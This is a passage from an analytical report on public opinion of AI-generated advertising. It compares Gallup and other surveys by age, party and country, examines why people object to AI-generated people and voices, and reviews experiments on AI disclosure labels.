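| Ages 30–44 | 51% |
| Ages 45–59 | 38% |
| Ages 60 and older | 46% |
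| Democrats | 59% |
| Independents | 49% |
| Republicans | 36% |

### Age

The negative share drops 15 points after age 30, is lowest at 45–59, and is 8 points higher among people aged 60 and over. The published margins of error apply only to the whole sample. Dividing the effective sample of about 1,670 in proportion to the population gives each age group a margin of 4 or 5 points, and the difference between two groups a margin of 6 or 7. The 15-point drop is well beyond that margin, but the 8-point rise is only just beyond it and could be mostly chance.

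Young adults are also more likely to object to each use. Among those under 30, 31% object to using AI for drafts, 60% to AI-made final content and 73% to AI-generated people or voices, according to eMarketer. Most of them therefore object to AI-made final content of any kind, while most adults overall object only to AI-generated people or voices.

For AI-generated people and voices, the figure is 73% among adults under 30 and 62% among all adults. About a fifth of US adults are under 30, so the figure for those 30 and older must be about 59% (0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 59 ≈ 62).

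| Opinion | Under 30 | 30 and older (estimate) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about AI ads in general | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| Reject drafting use | 31% | 24% | 7 |
| Reject AI-made final content | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Reject AI-generated people or voices | 73% | 59% | 14 |

The estimates for use in drafts and in final content count everyone who didn't accept that use as rejecting it, so the true share of older adults who reject it may be slightly lower.

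Young adults differ less from older adults on AI-generated people than on AI advertising in general. If they had answered as older adults did, the national share objecting to AI-generated people would have been 59% instead of 62%, still a clear majority. The objection is common among older adults too, even though many of them have no complaint about AI ads in general.

Under the simple model used for the national results, in which anyone who accepts a later use also accepts the earlier ones, the largest group of under-30s, about 31%, would accept none of the three uses. Another 29% would accept only drafting, and 13% would accept drafting and final content. The remaining 27% would accept all three, compared with 38% nationally, where they are the largest group.

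### Possible reasons for the age gap

Gallup presents the result as part of a wider loss of enthusiasm for AI among young people. Answers to the other AI questions in the Business in Society survey support this, and Gallup has asked those questions for several years, unlike the advertising ones. The figures below come from Gallup's release on attitudes to AI and the 2025 Gallup report.

| Opinion | Under 30, 2025 | Under 30, 2026 | All adults, 2025 | All adults, 2026 |
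|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% | 31% | 39% |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 62% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Young adults used to be less worried about AI than other adults. In 2023, 30% of under-30s thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. In 2024 the figures were 27% and 31%. Young adults became the more worried group in 2025, and the gap has since widened. The share of them who don't trust businesses at all on AI also rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

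Some of these changes could come from turnover within the age groups. Between May 2025 and May 2026, roughly a twelfth of the 18-to-29 group turned 30, and new 18-year-olds took their place. Even if none of the people who left had thought AI harmful and all of the newcomers did, the harm figure would have risen by only about 8 points, not 11. Unless sampling error inflated the rise, some young adults must have changed their minds. Probably many did, because the newcomers are very unlikely to have differed that much from the people they replaced.

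Young adults are less likely than older adults to trust businesses with AI, but this difference can explain at most about 9 points of the 21-point age gap in dislike of AI ads. About 80% of under-30s express little or no trust, compared with an estimated 71% of older adults. If age made no difference to dislike of AI ads among distrustful people or among trusting people, young adults would be more negative only because more of them are distrustful. The age gap would then be about 9 points even if every distrustful person disliked AI ads and no trusting person did.

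The same reasoning applies to the belief that AI does more harm than good. That belief is about 10 points more common among under-30s than among older adults, so on its own it could explain at most 10 points of the age gap. A finer measure, such as how strongly people distrust businesses, might explain more. The two opinions together might also explain more, although many people presumably hold both.

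Expected job losses are a weaker explanation. Among adults aged 45 to 59, 84% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 75% of under-30s, yet the older group is the least negative about AI ads. Marco Marabelli, a Bentley professor of computer information systems, says on Bentley University's page that students and young professionals fear for their own futures and care more about AI's use of electricity and water. Gallup's jobs question is about the national total, so it can't test whether fears for their own futures explain young people's answers. A 55-year-old may expect millions of jobs to disappear and still feel fairly safe until retirement.

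Other pollsters disagree on which age group worries most about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found almost no difference between under-30s (73%) and people aged 30 to 49 (74%). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, as the most pessimistic.

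Pew's survey also casts doubt on general wariness of AI as the main reason young adults are more negative about AI ads. It found that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021, which confirms the trend in Gallup's figures with a different panel and question. Concern was highest, at 59%, among people 65 and over. If general concern drove opinions of advertising, the oldest adults should dislike AI ads about as much as the youngest do, but in Gallup's survey they are about 20 points less negative.

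Part of that difference may be that more older adults have no opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports that older adults are more unsure about what AI will do over the next 20 years. Older people in Gallup's survey may likewise have chosen "neither" more often. If so, a low share of negative answers wouldn't mean they approve.

eMarketer suggests social media as a cause, since young people spend a lot of time there and run into deepfakes and AI-made misinformation. This is plausible, and would fit an objection that is stronger for ads than for AI in general. But nobody has tested it against these answers. Gallup would need to compare heavy and light users of the same age.

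The larger problem is that these are all correlations between groups, which don't establish cause. Distrust of AI might turn people against AI ads, or a year of bad AI ads might have made people distrust AI. Without earlier figures on ads, the survey can't show whether young adults' opinion of them fell along with their trust in AI. A single survey also can't separate the effects of age and generation. Today's 25-year-olds may dislike AI ads less by the time they are 50, or they may still dislike them.

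### Party

Democrats are the most likely to feel negative about AI ads (59%) and Republicans the least likely (36%). Republicans are also the most likely to feel positive, though fewer than three in ten do, and they are more open than others to AI-made final content. The parties differ less on AI-generated people and voices, which majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans call unacceptable.

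The party gap explains little of the age gap. If Democrats were 10 percentage points more common among under-30s than among older adults, and Republicans 10 points less common, that difference would make young adults only about 2 points more negative (10% of the 23-point party gap).

Gallup connects Republicans' milder view of AI ads with their greater trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 35% of Republicans and 27% of all adults had at least some trust, though the Republican figure had fallen from 41% a year earlier. Beliefs about danger seem to matter less, because they apparently differ less by party than trust does. In a July poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as risky for society.

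The gap may also be new. In a yearly poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 (Axios, 2026). By May 2026 the difference was 12 points. Axios notes that the White House went from Democratic to Republican control in between.

In some other polls, the party gap was reversed. MediaPost's *Sentiment Toward AI In Marketing Differs By Political Party*, an undated article, reports that 58% of registered Republicans thought AI would make advertising and marketing worse, compared with 43% of registered Democrats. The article also compares people who had and hadn't tried AI, so it probably dates from the first year or two of chatbots. In CivicScience's *Consumers Are Becoming Increasingly Negative Toward the Use of AI in Advertising*, also undated, Democrats were the most likely to think better of a brand for using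 AI in its ads, and independents leaned most negative. A party gap that can reverse within a few years probably reflects the politics of the time more than a settled view of advertising, so advertisers would be unwise to plan around it.

### What advertising executives expect

Executives badly overestimate how much young people like AI ads. In the IAB and Sonata Insights survey, 82% of the 104 executives believed that Gen Z and millennials felt very or somewhat positive about AI-generated ads. Of the 505 consumers from those generations, only 45% did, according to MarketingProfs' *AI Ads* (2026). Similarly, 46% of executives thought brands using such ads were "forward thinking", and 22% of the consumers agreed. (Beet.TV's account has the direction backwards and describes young consumers as less hostile than executives assume.)

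IAB reports that the gap between expectation and reality widened from 32 points in 2024 to 37 in 2026. The 37-point gap is too large to be chance, but the 5-point increase could easily be. IAB surveyed only 104 executives, so the margin of error on the 82% alone would be about 7 points even if it had chosen them at random.

Within the consumer sample, 39% of Gen Z felt negative about AI ads, compared with 20% of millennials. EMARKETER's *AI ads win over millennials, but Gen Z still isn't convinced* (2026) reports group sizes of 150 for Gen Z (aged 16 to 27) and 150 for millennials (aged 28 to 43). With groups that small, the 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Gen Z is very likely more negative, but the gap could be from about 9 to 29 points.

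Gallup's closest age groups are far more negative, at 66% and 51%. The share of young people who dislike AI ads therefore differs by about 30 points between the two surveys, but the gap between generations is similar, at 15 points in Gallup's survey and 19 in the other.

IAB's survey included 16- and 17-year-olds, which could explain some of the 30-point difference but can't be the main reason for it. YPulse's *How Does Gen Z Really Feel About AI Marketing?* (2026) found that teenagers were mixed or neutral about AI marketing and young adults were far more sceptical. But even if a sixth of IAB's Gen Z respondents were under 18 and none of them felt negative, the negative share among the rest would be only 47%.

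Timing may have contributed, because IAB finished its survey in January and Gallup started in May, while young people's opinions of AI were worsening. YPulse reports that the share of people aged 13 to 39 who think AI has a positive impact on the world fell from 77% to 55% in a year.

The questions also differed. IAB asked about AI-generated ads, which might bring to mind a funny video. Gallup asked about "businesses using artificial intelligence" in a questionnaire that also covered prices and profits. 80% of its respondents thought businesses had raised prices more than necessary. If the questions about prices and profits came first, they could have made people less forgiving.

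### Britain, Poland and Australia

YouGov (2026) is the closest foreign equivalent to Gallup's question about people and voices. On 6 and 7 July, it asked 2,012 British adults about AI-generated actors. It found that 69% had seen such actors in online ads, including 49% who had seen them very or fairly often. Of those who had seen them, 76% disliked them and 68% found them less convincing than human actors.

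The British figure of 76% covers only the 69% of Britons who had noticed AI-generated actors, so it isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 62%. People who both noticed and disliked them make up about 52% of the public (76% of 69%). If all of the other 31% would dislike them too, the total would be 83%, and if none would, it would stay at 52%. Gallup's figure falls within that range, so these figures are not good evidence that Britons are more hostile than Americans.

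YouGov also asked about particular purposes, and the answers varied enormously.

| Purpose of the AI-generated actor | Britons who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Humour | 45% |
| Background characters | 44% |
| Entertainment or storytelling | 38% |
| Explaining services | 30% |
| Product demonstrations | 23% |
| Financial claims | 7% |
| Health claims | 6% |

No purpose for using AI-generated people in advertisements had majority support, but several times as many people accepted them in the back row of a stadium as accepted one recommending a pension.

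The British age gap is smaller than the American one. YouGov found that 83% of people aged 18 to 34 would trust a brand less for using AI-generated actors, compared with 74% of those over 55. Young people also seem more distrustful in Poland. Euronews' *KI in der Werbung* (2026) reports that about 73% of young Poles lose trust in brands whose ads carry an AI label, while older people are less concerned.

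The age pattern is different in Australia. YouGov's *45% of Australians say AI-generated ads* describes a poll of 1,046 adults between 7 and 12 May 2026, at almost the same time as Gallup's survey. It found that 40% were uncomfortable with brands "using mainly AI" to create ads and 25% were comfortable. Comfort was highest among Gen Z (35%) and millennials (34%), and older Australians were more likely to say that AI ads damaged their trust in a brand. This is the best evidence against treating young people's hostility as universal, since neither the date nor the general subject of the question can explain the difference from Gallup's results.

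### American polls in which the young are keener

Several American polls from 2025 also found younger people more favourable. One was a CivicScience poll of 1,119 adults on 9 and 10 July (EMARKETER, *Over 30% of Consumers in Every Age Group Say AI in Ads*, 2025). Among adults under 30, 18% said they would be more likely to buy from a brand that used AI in its ads, compared with 1% of those over 65 (EMARKETER, *Many US adults avoid, distrust brands that use AI ads*). Among those over 65, 42% said they would be less likely to buy, compared with roughly a third of younger adults.

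Opinions may have shifted since then. Gallup's trends show young adults becoming more negative about AI between May 2025 and May 2026, so a poll in July 2025 could have reached them partway through that change. This can't be the full explanation, because under-30s were already slightly more negative about AI than other adults in Gallup's 2025 survey. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, which is undated, also reports that younger Americans generally view AI more favourably.

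Another possibility is that young people hold stronger opinions in both directions. *How consumers feel about the use of AI in advertising*, a 2025 study of 1,000 US consumers by the market research company Zappi, found that 23% of people aged 18 to 35 liked a brand more for using AI in its ads, compared with 18% overall. The same age group was also the most likely to like the brand less, at 34% compared with 30% overall. Two-thirds of people aged 56 to 75 said the use of AI made no difference.

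Gallup's release concentrates on negative views, but it shows that young respondents were not evenly split between negative and positive. With 66% negative, at most 34% could be positive.

Men and women differ more consistently than the age groups do. In both Zappi's study and the Australian poll, men were more favourable to AI advertising than women were. EMARKETER cites a survey by the research firm Attest in which 52% of women and 41% of men were not OK with AI-generated models. It suggests this is because such models risk promoting unrealistic standards of beauty.

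### How the wording moves the numbers

The answer options offered in a poll can change a result by 20 points or more. Pollsters have often asked whether AI ads would make people less likely to buy from a brand, so that question is convenient for comparing polls.

Marketing Brew (2026) reports that 63% of consumers worldwide said yes in research by The Harris Poll with the advertising agencies' trade body 4As and the advertising technology company Infillion. Pirc (2026), in *Why AI-Created Advertising Can Hurt Purchase Likelihood*, found 41% in a survey of 500 consumers by the research firm Lab42. An undated CivicScience poll found 36%.

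Lab42 and CivicScience both let people say that it would make no difference, and 44% and 54% did so, respectively. The Harris results read like responses to statements that people could agree or disagree with. That format gives people who don't much care no obvious answer, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. If half of Lab42's indifferent 44% had agreed that they would be less likely to buy, the share saying so would have risen from 41% to 63%, the same as Harris's figure. The match is a coincidence, and the Harris respondents came from several countries, but a question's format can easily turn a minority into a large majority.

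Answers also vary with the adjectives used to describe the ads. MediaPost's *Quality, Context Of AI Is Important To Marketers, Consumers* (2026) reports that 42% of consumers said low-quality or "uncanny" AI ads would worsen their opinion of a brand, while 40% viewed polished, professional AI ads positively. Gallup's questions don't include adjectives like these.

The table compares general questions about AI advertising with YouGov's British question about AI-generated actors.

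| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | Businesses using AI to create ads | 49% | 19% |
| YouGov, Australia | 1,046 adults, May 2026 | Comfort with brands using mainly AI to create ads | 40% | 25% |
| CivicScience, in EMARKETER | 1,119 US adults, July 2025 | Opinion of brands that use AI in ads | 37% | 22% |
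| Zappi | 1,000 US consumers, 2025 | Liking AI in advertising | About a third | About a third |
| IAB and Sonata Insights, in MarketingProfs | 505 US consumers aged 16–43, October 2025 to January 2026 | AI-generated ads | 39% of Gen Z, 20% of millennials | 45% |
| YouGov, Britain | 2,012 adults, July 2026 | AI-generated actors, among people who had seen them | 76% | Not given |

Among the general polls of all adults, Gallup's has the highest negative share and the lowest positive share. Its sampling may be part of the reason. YouGov's Australian respondents belong to a panel that rewards them with points, and careless answers are more common in opt-in samples than in Gallup's panel. People who click at random on a five-point scale choose a positive answer 40% of the time and a negative one equally often. If a fifth of respondents did that, a true figure of 19% positive would come out as 23%,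 much closer to the results from YouGov and CivicScience. But Gallup's 49% negative would fall only to 47%, so random clicking can't explain most of the difference in negative answers.

Gallup's result on finished content is less unusual. The media-monitoring company Meltwater and YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 people in seven markets for a report published in April 2026. The Daily Tribune (2026), a Philippine newspaper, reports that 47% were willing to accept AI-generated content in advertising, compared with 53% in entertainment and 21% in news. The 47% for advertising is close to Gallup's 53% for AI-made final content, despite the different countries and wording.

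## Why people object to AI-generated people and voices

Gallup didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but its survey figures can be used to test each plausible reason. While 62% of adults reject AI-generated people or voices, at most 47% reject AI-made final content in general, and at most 25% reject AI for drafting. Any single reason for the 62% would also have to explain why the other two figures are lower. Worry about photographers' jobs, for example, should apply to any AI-made picture, whether or not it shows a person.

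A reason can fail that test and still matter, because people can object for different reasons. Suppose that five unrelated reasons each persuade 18% of adults, and that one is enough to make someone object. The share who object would then be

1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%, although no reason persuades even a fifth of the public. Lab42's survey found a similar spread of concerns about brands' use of AI. According to Pirc, the two most common were doubt about whether the information is accurate (29%) and a feeling that marketing becomes less human (27%).

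### Deception

Viewers normally assume that a woman in an ad exists, so an advertiser that invents one gives them a false belief. A clear label should correct that belief, but the 62% who object in Gallup's survey are objecting to a use that the business has disclosed, so concealment can't be their whole objection.

YouGov found that 94% of Britons think companies should disclose AI-generated actors. Since 45% accept such actors for humour, at least 39% must accept them for that purpose and also want disclosure. Some respondents called AI-generated actors acceptable "as long as [the viewer is] aware". Gallup's 62% shouldn't include people whose only condition is disclosure.

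Viewers who see a label may still hold other false beliefs. They know that the woman doesn't exist, but not whether the dress would hang that way on a real person. More than half of respondents in a US survey for the company Auros weren't sure that products advertised with AI would match their descriptions, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *43% американцев столкнулись с вводящей в заблуждение рекламой с ИИ* (2026). Gallup's respondents may also have doubted that viewers would notice a label. But both worries also apply to an AI-made picture of a dress with nobody in it, so they don't explain why people and voices are less acceptable than final content in general.

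### Performers' work

An AI-generated presenter takes a job that an actor might have had. Supporters of New York's labelling law made this argument alongside the one about deception. Rebecca Damon of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said the law's protections "mitigate performance replacement", according to Hughes (2026), *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI*. Washington State University's *Americans report perceptions and expectations concerning AI‑driven marketing* describes a 2024 survey of 1,000 US adults in which 39% named misleading content as a main concern about AI in marketing and 34% named job loss.

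Job losses do not seem to fully explain the objection to AI-generated people. AI-made final content also replaces workers, including photographers, copywriters, illustrators and editors, yet AI-generated people are more unpopular by at least 15 points. The British figures also fit this explanation poorly. Nearly twice as many Britons accept AI-generated background characters as accept AI-generated product demonstrators, even though a crowd scene can employ hundreds of extras and a demonstration only one presenter.

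Perhaps people sympathise most with the workers they can see, such as the performer in an advertisement, and may never think about the retoucher. When Levi's announced that it would use AI-generated models to increase the diversity of its campaigns, critics asked why it was replacing human models, according to SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help*. A fair test would show everyone the same AI-generated presenter and tell a random half that the brand had also paid a human performer the usual fee. If people object partly because performers lose work, that half should object less.

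### Use of a real person's likeness

Copying someone's face or voice without permission wrongs that person, even if every viewer knows it's a copy. Someone who objects only for this reason should reject what Francheska Pujols alleges Rainbow did, accept H&M's paid replicas, and have little against a wholly invented person. Gallup describes its question as being about creating people or voices, so concern about consent could explain most of the 62% only if respondents were thinking of copies of celebrities, or of the real people whose pictures developers use to train the software.

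Three experiments at Southern Methodist University (SMU) offer some support for the idea that the pictures used to train an AI affect how people respond to its images. More than 700 US women aged 18 to 54 rated ads in which a fictitious fashion brand promoted body positivity, the acceptance of bodies of all shapes and sizes. Labelling the plus-size models as AI-generated lowered women's opinion of the brand and made them less inclined to buy from it. Adding one sentence to explain that the AI had learned only from licensed photos of real people with diverse body types brought ratings back to the level of ads without AI.

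But that sentence mentions permission, real people and diversity, and it shows that the company is willing to explain itself. Any of these reassurances could have raised the ratings. To isolate the effect of permission, the researchers would need to compare these ratings with those for the same sentence without the word "licensed".

Concern about consent seems widespread. Inderscience (2026) summarises a survey on deepfake advertising in which younger and more technically minded respondents were more open to the practice, but most still had ethical concerns. Respondents across demographic groups worried about consent and manipulation. They also reacted better to the term "artificial media" than to "deepfake", even for identical technology. This may reflect concern about consent, since "deepfake" often brings to mind a stolen face, but the word also has a bad reputation generally.

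### Unease at almost-human figures

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, but that their liking drops sharply when it is almost but not quite human and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. He called this drop the uncanny valley. In one of the studies covered by the systematic review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a participant described the feeling about virtual influencers: "It looks very human, but it is not".

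Unlike worries about jobs, this unease easily explains why people object more to AI-generated people than to AI-generated final content in general, since objects such as sofas can't seem almost human. It is a less convincing explanation for voices, at least if listeners can mistake them for real ones. Respondents would also have had to feel this unease about figures they remembered or imagined.

Chu, Looi and Liu (2026), in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers*, combined 46 experiments and found that human-like virtual influencers made a better impression than anime-like ones and did more to make people intend to act, for instance by buying. The two types did equally well on the other outcomes. This is good evidence against a general preference for cartoons, which we would expect if people objected to realism itself. It doesn't rule out an uncanny valley,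 because the human-like group could include both eerie figures and figures realistic enough to avoid it.

Some of the unease seems to come from knowing that AI made the ad. Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee of the University of Mississippi ran two experiments with emotional AI-generated video ads. *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that telling viewers about the AI could make an ad seem eerier, although a label doesn't change how the people in the ad look. Magee describes the viewer's thought as "Machines do not feel, but this machine is telling me that it does" in *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (University of Mississippi, 2026).

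Better software should reduce the unease caused by visible flaws, such as distorted fingers. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) already finds that AI-made images attract more clicks than human-made ones when they don't look AI-made. But better software won't help with viewers who are uneasy because they know there is no real person behind the image or voice.

### An invented person can't have used the product

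The claim "I've used this cream for a month" is false if the speaker doesn't exist, even if the cream is good. Even without such a claim, a smiling person holding a jar suggests a satisfied customer.

People doubt virtual influencers more when they promote some products than others. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, a research review, reports that consumers may accept that virtual influencers can see and hear but doubt what they say about touch, smell or taste. The disadvantage shrinks when the message is about something people can see or hear, so a virtual influencer should be better at selling headphones than perfume. Health products are even harder for virtual influencers to promote. Rozy, a South Korean virtual influencer, has promoted health supplements despite having no body for them to affect. *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health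 supplement advertising* links this problem to doubts about credibility.

YouGov's British results fit this explanation better than the others. Acceptance of AI-generated actors rises from 6% for health claims to 45% for humour, with product demonstrations in between. Broadly, the less viewers have to rely on the presenter's word, the more people accept an artificial presenter. Explanations based on lost work or unease don't predict this pattern, because an AI-generated actor replaces a human and looks the same whatever the script.

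The pattern might also arise because Britons dislike hearing financial claims from any paid performer, since a misleading pension ad can do much more damage than a bad joke. To test this, YouGov would need to ask about human actors too. Also, 55% don't accept AI-generated actors even for humour, where the performer doesn't need to have tried the product.

Experiments on influencers have produced mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (2025), which covers 135 experimental studies, found human social media influencers more effective than virtual ones, but also more effective than celebrities, who can try a product. Chu and colleagues found that people had less favourable attitudes to virtual influencers and their messages than to human ones, but found no difference in people's intentions or behaviour. The disadvantage also became negligible when the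 virtual influencer had a large following. A large following doesn't enable a virtual influencer to try a product, so inexperience with the product is unlikely to be the main cause of the disadvantage.

A speaker can also have the relevant experience and still seem insincere. Innovate LI's *Study* describes an experiment in which people imagined a heartfelt message from a salesperson who had helped them buy a set of weights. Those who learned that AI had written it said the message violated their moral principles, and they were less likely to recommend the shop. The salesperson in this scenario was real but hadn't written the message. Actors don't usually write their own lines either, but audiences already know that.

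### Models who represent a group

In some ads, whom the model represents matters more than what she says. The women in the SMU experiments thought the body-positivity brand was hypocritical because it celebrated human bodies without showing any real ones. Concrete details about the brand's actions, such as making the clothes in sizes XXS to 6XL, reduced this reaction.

*Synthetic Diversity* (Hadi, Uduehi and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to AI-generated models of different races. According to a summary by the Advertising Research Foundation, disclosing that Black models were AI-generated could lower people's ratings of the brand by making it seem less authentic and less committed to diversity. Similar effects didn't appear for White models. In both cases the same software took a job from a human model, so a general dislike of AI-generated people should have lowered the ratings in both.

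AI-generated models may offend the people they are meant to represent. *Inauthentic inclusion* reports four studies, including one with LGBTQIA+ consumers and another with disabled consumers. A brand's plan to use AI-generated models instead of human ones threatened participants' sense of identity and made them feel that they belonged less, which lowered their opinion of the brand. The effect was weaker when people believed the brand sincerely wanted to represent them. Most ads make no claim about inclusion, so this can't explain much of the 62%, but it could matter a lot for campaigns about inclusion.

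### A cheap-looking advertisement

An expensive ad is some evidence, though weak, that a company expects its product to sell. If viewers think the company used AI to avoid paying for a shoot, they may wonder where else it cut costs. Sostav reports that in the Auros survey, 36% expected products from advertisers that use AI to be lower quality, and 17% expected them to be higher quality.

*The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025) tested whether an advertiser's stated reason for using AI affects how people respond to an ad. Each of 209 people from a Chinese online panel saw one of four versions. Three used AI-generated images, with a banner saying that the purpose was cost efficiency, privacy protection or visual appeal. The fourth used images that its banner described as real and shown with the subject's approval. Compared with the real images, the cost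 explanation significantly reduced trust and willingness to buy. The privacy explanation produced ratings similar to those of the real images, and the ratings for visual appeal were slightly but not significantly lower.

The effect was small. Differences between the versions accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Each group had only about 52 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It is therefore stronger evidence that admitting a cost motive does harm than that giving a privacy motive does not. Few real advertisers would state in an ad that they used AI to save money, though viewers may guess it.

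Choi, of the University of Mississippi, says the complaint is about taking a "shortcut" and weakens when AI is essential to the idea. His example is Coca-Cola's Create Real Magic, a 2023 platform where fans made AI art with the company's logo. Producing thousands of individual pictures would have been hard without AI, whereas an ordinary commercial can use a human actor.

Cheapness has the same weakness as job loss as an explanation of Gallup's results. An AI-generated image of a sofa saves money too, so if cheapness were the reason, AI use in final content in general should be about as unpopular as AI-generated people. But viewers may notice a missing actor more readily than a missing photographer. Some AI ads may also be worse. Peruta (2026), writing in *Research* about what appears to be the Ipsos and Syracuse test, reports that AI-made ads did less well even when people couldn't tell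 them apart from human-made ones, which can't be explained by objections that depend on knowing an ad was made with AI.

### Distrust of companies that use AI

According to Marketing Brew, 78% of consumers in the Harris Poll research for the 4As and Infillion said AI makes ads feel less authentic, and more than two-thirds saw AI as largely a "marketing ploy".

Distrust of companies alone does not explain why people object to AI-generated people and voices. According to Gallup, 75% accept using AI to draft ads, but only 27% have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, so at least 48% accept AI drafting without that trust. Most Republicans also reject AI-generated people and voices, even though they trust businesses most on AI.

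The Attest survey gives more support to general distrust. If it questioned equal numbers of women and men, about 47% of respondents weren't OK with AI-generated models, almost the same as the 46% EMARKETER reported as not OK with any AI in ads. Depicting people therefore seems to have added little or nothing to the objection in that survey.

Distrust may also grow as the audience sees AI's output more directly. People don't have to trust a company much to accept its staff brainstorming with a chatbot, since someone will check the ideas before anything appears. This could explain why acceptance falls from drafting to final content. Explaining the further fall for people and voices also requires one of the other reasons, such as unease or the absence of a real customer.

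### What is new about an AI-generated person

Advertisers can fairly say that advertising has never depended on literal truth. Actors play satisfied customers, retouchers remove pores and narrow waists, and cartoon animals promote cereal. Mir reports in *As AI models go mainstream, fashion grapples with ethics* that the founders of Seraphinne Vallora argued their AI models for Guess were no different from traditional retouched advertising. Some human models worried about job security and beauty standards.

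Advertisers also have reasons for using invented people that are unrelated to deception. *A study on the influence of virtual idol endorsers* lists control over the character's words and behaviour, more predictable costs than a celebrity's, and very little risk of a scandal. A small company that can't afford a cast might also be able to show its clothes on a wider range of bodies. Joe Phua, one of the SMU researchers, thinks AI could let more consumers see themselves represented.

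If the test is harm to the buyer, many familiar advertising practices are worse than many uses of AI-generated people. For example, retouching a real woman's wrinkles in an ad for wrinkle cream misleads buyers about what the cream does, whereas showing an AI-generated woman at a bus stop in an insurance ad misleads them about almost nothing that matters.

Still, a retouched photograph starts with a real person, and an actor has to agree to say the line. That agreement is a weak safeguard because many actors will say most things for a fee, but a person with a reputation can refuse to claim that a supplement cured her. Cartoons don't need this safeguard because viewers can see that they aren't real customers.

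Computer graphics could already replace human performers before generative AI, as Lil Miquela shows, but the cost kept such figures rare. Almost any advertiser can now cheaply produce a human figure that viewers may take for a real person, without anyone having agreed to appear, and can produce a different person for every audience.

The adults who object most in Gallup's survey are under 30 and grew up with computer-generated characters. That familiarity evidently hasn't been enough to make AI-generated people acceptable to them. Magee expects people to get used to AI as they got used to computer graphics in films, and they may still do so.

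### One skincare advertisement, made four ways

Suppose a company wants an ad in which a woman with clear skin rubs in a cream and says, "My skin felt softer within a week." It could hire an actor, use a consenting model's digital replica, generate a fictional woman with AI, or commission a cartoon from a human animator. The table shows which objections would apply to each option.

| Reason for objecting | Paid actor | Consenting model's replica | Invented woman | Cartoon |
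|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about who is on screen | No | Yes, if unlabelled | Yes, if unlabelled | No |
| Lost work for performers | No | Partly, if the fee is lower | Yes | Partly, though it may need a voice actor |
| Likeness used without consent | No | No, within the agreed terms | Only through training pictures or an accidental resemblance | No |
| Unease at an almost-human figure | No | If the replica is flawed, or viewers know | If the figure is flawed, or viewers know | Unlikely |
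| Speaker hasn't used the cream | Possibly | Possibly | Certainly | Certainly, but few would expect it |
| Ad looks cheap | If badly made | If viewers see AI as a shortcut | If viewers see AI as a shortcut | If badly made |
| Distrust of companies that use AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the paid actor has never used the cream, her line is as false as the invented woman's. But the company can have the actor, or the model behind the replica, use the cream for a week and then ask whether her skin feels softer. The invented woman can't try the cream, so the company can only change her script.

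Even if the model loves the cream, software produced the replica's clear skin. The ad will therefore also mislead viewers who take that skin as evidence of results, just as heavy retouching of the actor would. An "AI-generated" label might warn them, but it wouldn't show them what the model's skin looked like after a week.

An AI-drawn cartoon would be a better comparison for the invented woman than the animator's version. Both would use AI and save an actor's fee, so objections about lost acting work, cost and distrust of AI would apply about equally. If people still objected more to the woman, the cause would probably be her realism, either because she looks eerie or because she seems to be a customer. An experimenter could separate these explanations by labelling both figures clearly and giving each a second script, "Now in a larger jar." Eeriness should make people object to the woman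 whichever line she speaks, whereas the lack of a real customer should matter much more when she claims to have softer skin.

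## What changes when an advertisement is labelled

If the skincare company labels its invented woman "AI-generated person", viewers who had taken her for a customer learn that she isn't real. They may respect the company for admitting it, think less of the company for inventing her, or both. Viewers who had already realized she was fake learn only that the company is willing to admit it.

A label is riskiest for a convincing ad. Most viewers in the Ipsos and Syracuse test didn't confidently identify the AI-made ads, so a label would have given them new information.

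### Isolating the effect of the label

To measure a label's effect, researchers show everyone the same ad and add the label for a randomly chosen half. Because the split is random, if the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the label is the cause. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* used this design with an AI-made ad and 304 people. The label made viewers more sceptical of the ad as an attempt to persuade them and lowered their trust.

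The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which labelled AI ads had a click-through rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human-made ads. This is less informative about labelling than comparing the same ad with and without a label, because the figure also includes the effect of any other differences between the ads.

Even the same-ad design measures only the net effect of two reactions, one to the company's candour and one to the news that AI made the ad. If candour raises trust by 0.3 points and the news lowers it by 0.8, researchers see a fall of 0.5. They would see the same fall if candour had no effect and the news lowered trust by 0.5. To separate the reactions, they could tell everyone that AI made the ad and have only a random half also hear it from the company. Any difference in trust between the two groups would then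 come from the company's candour.

In *The Cost of Transparency* (2026), Kerim, Murphy and colleagues tested a "human made" label alongside "AI assisted" and "AI generated". The "human made" label serves as a control to check whether a label of any kind distracts people from the ad.

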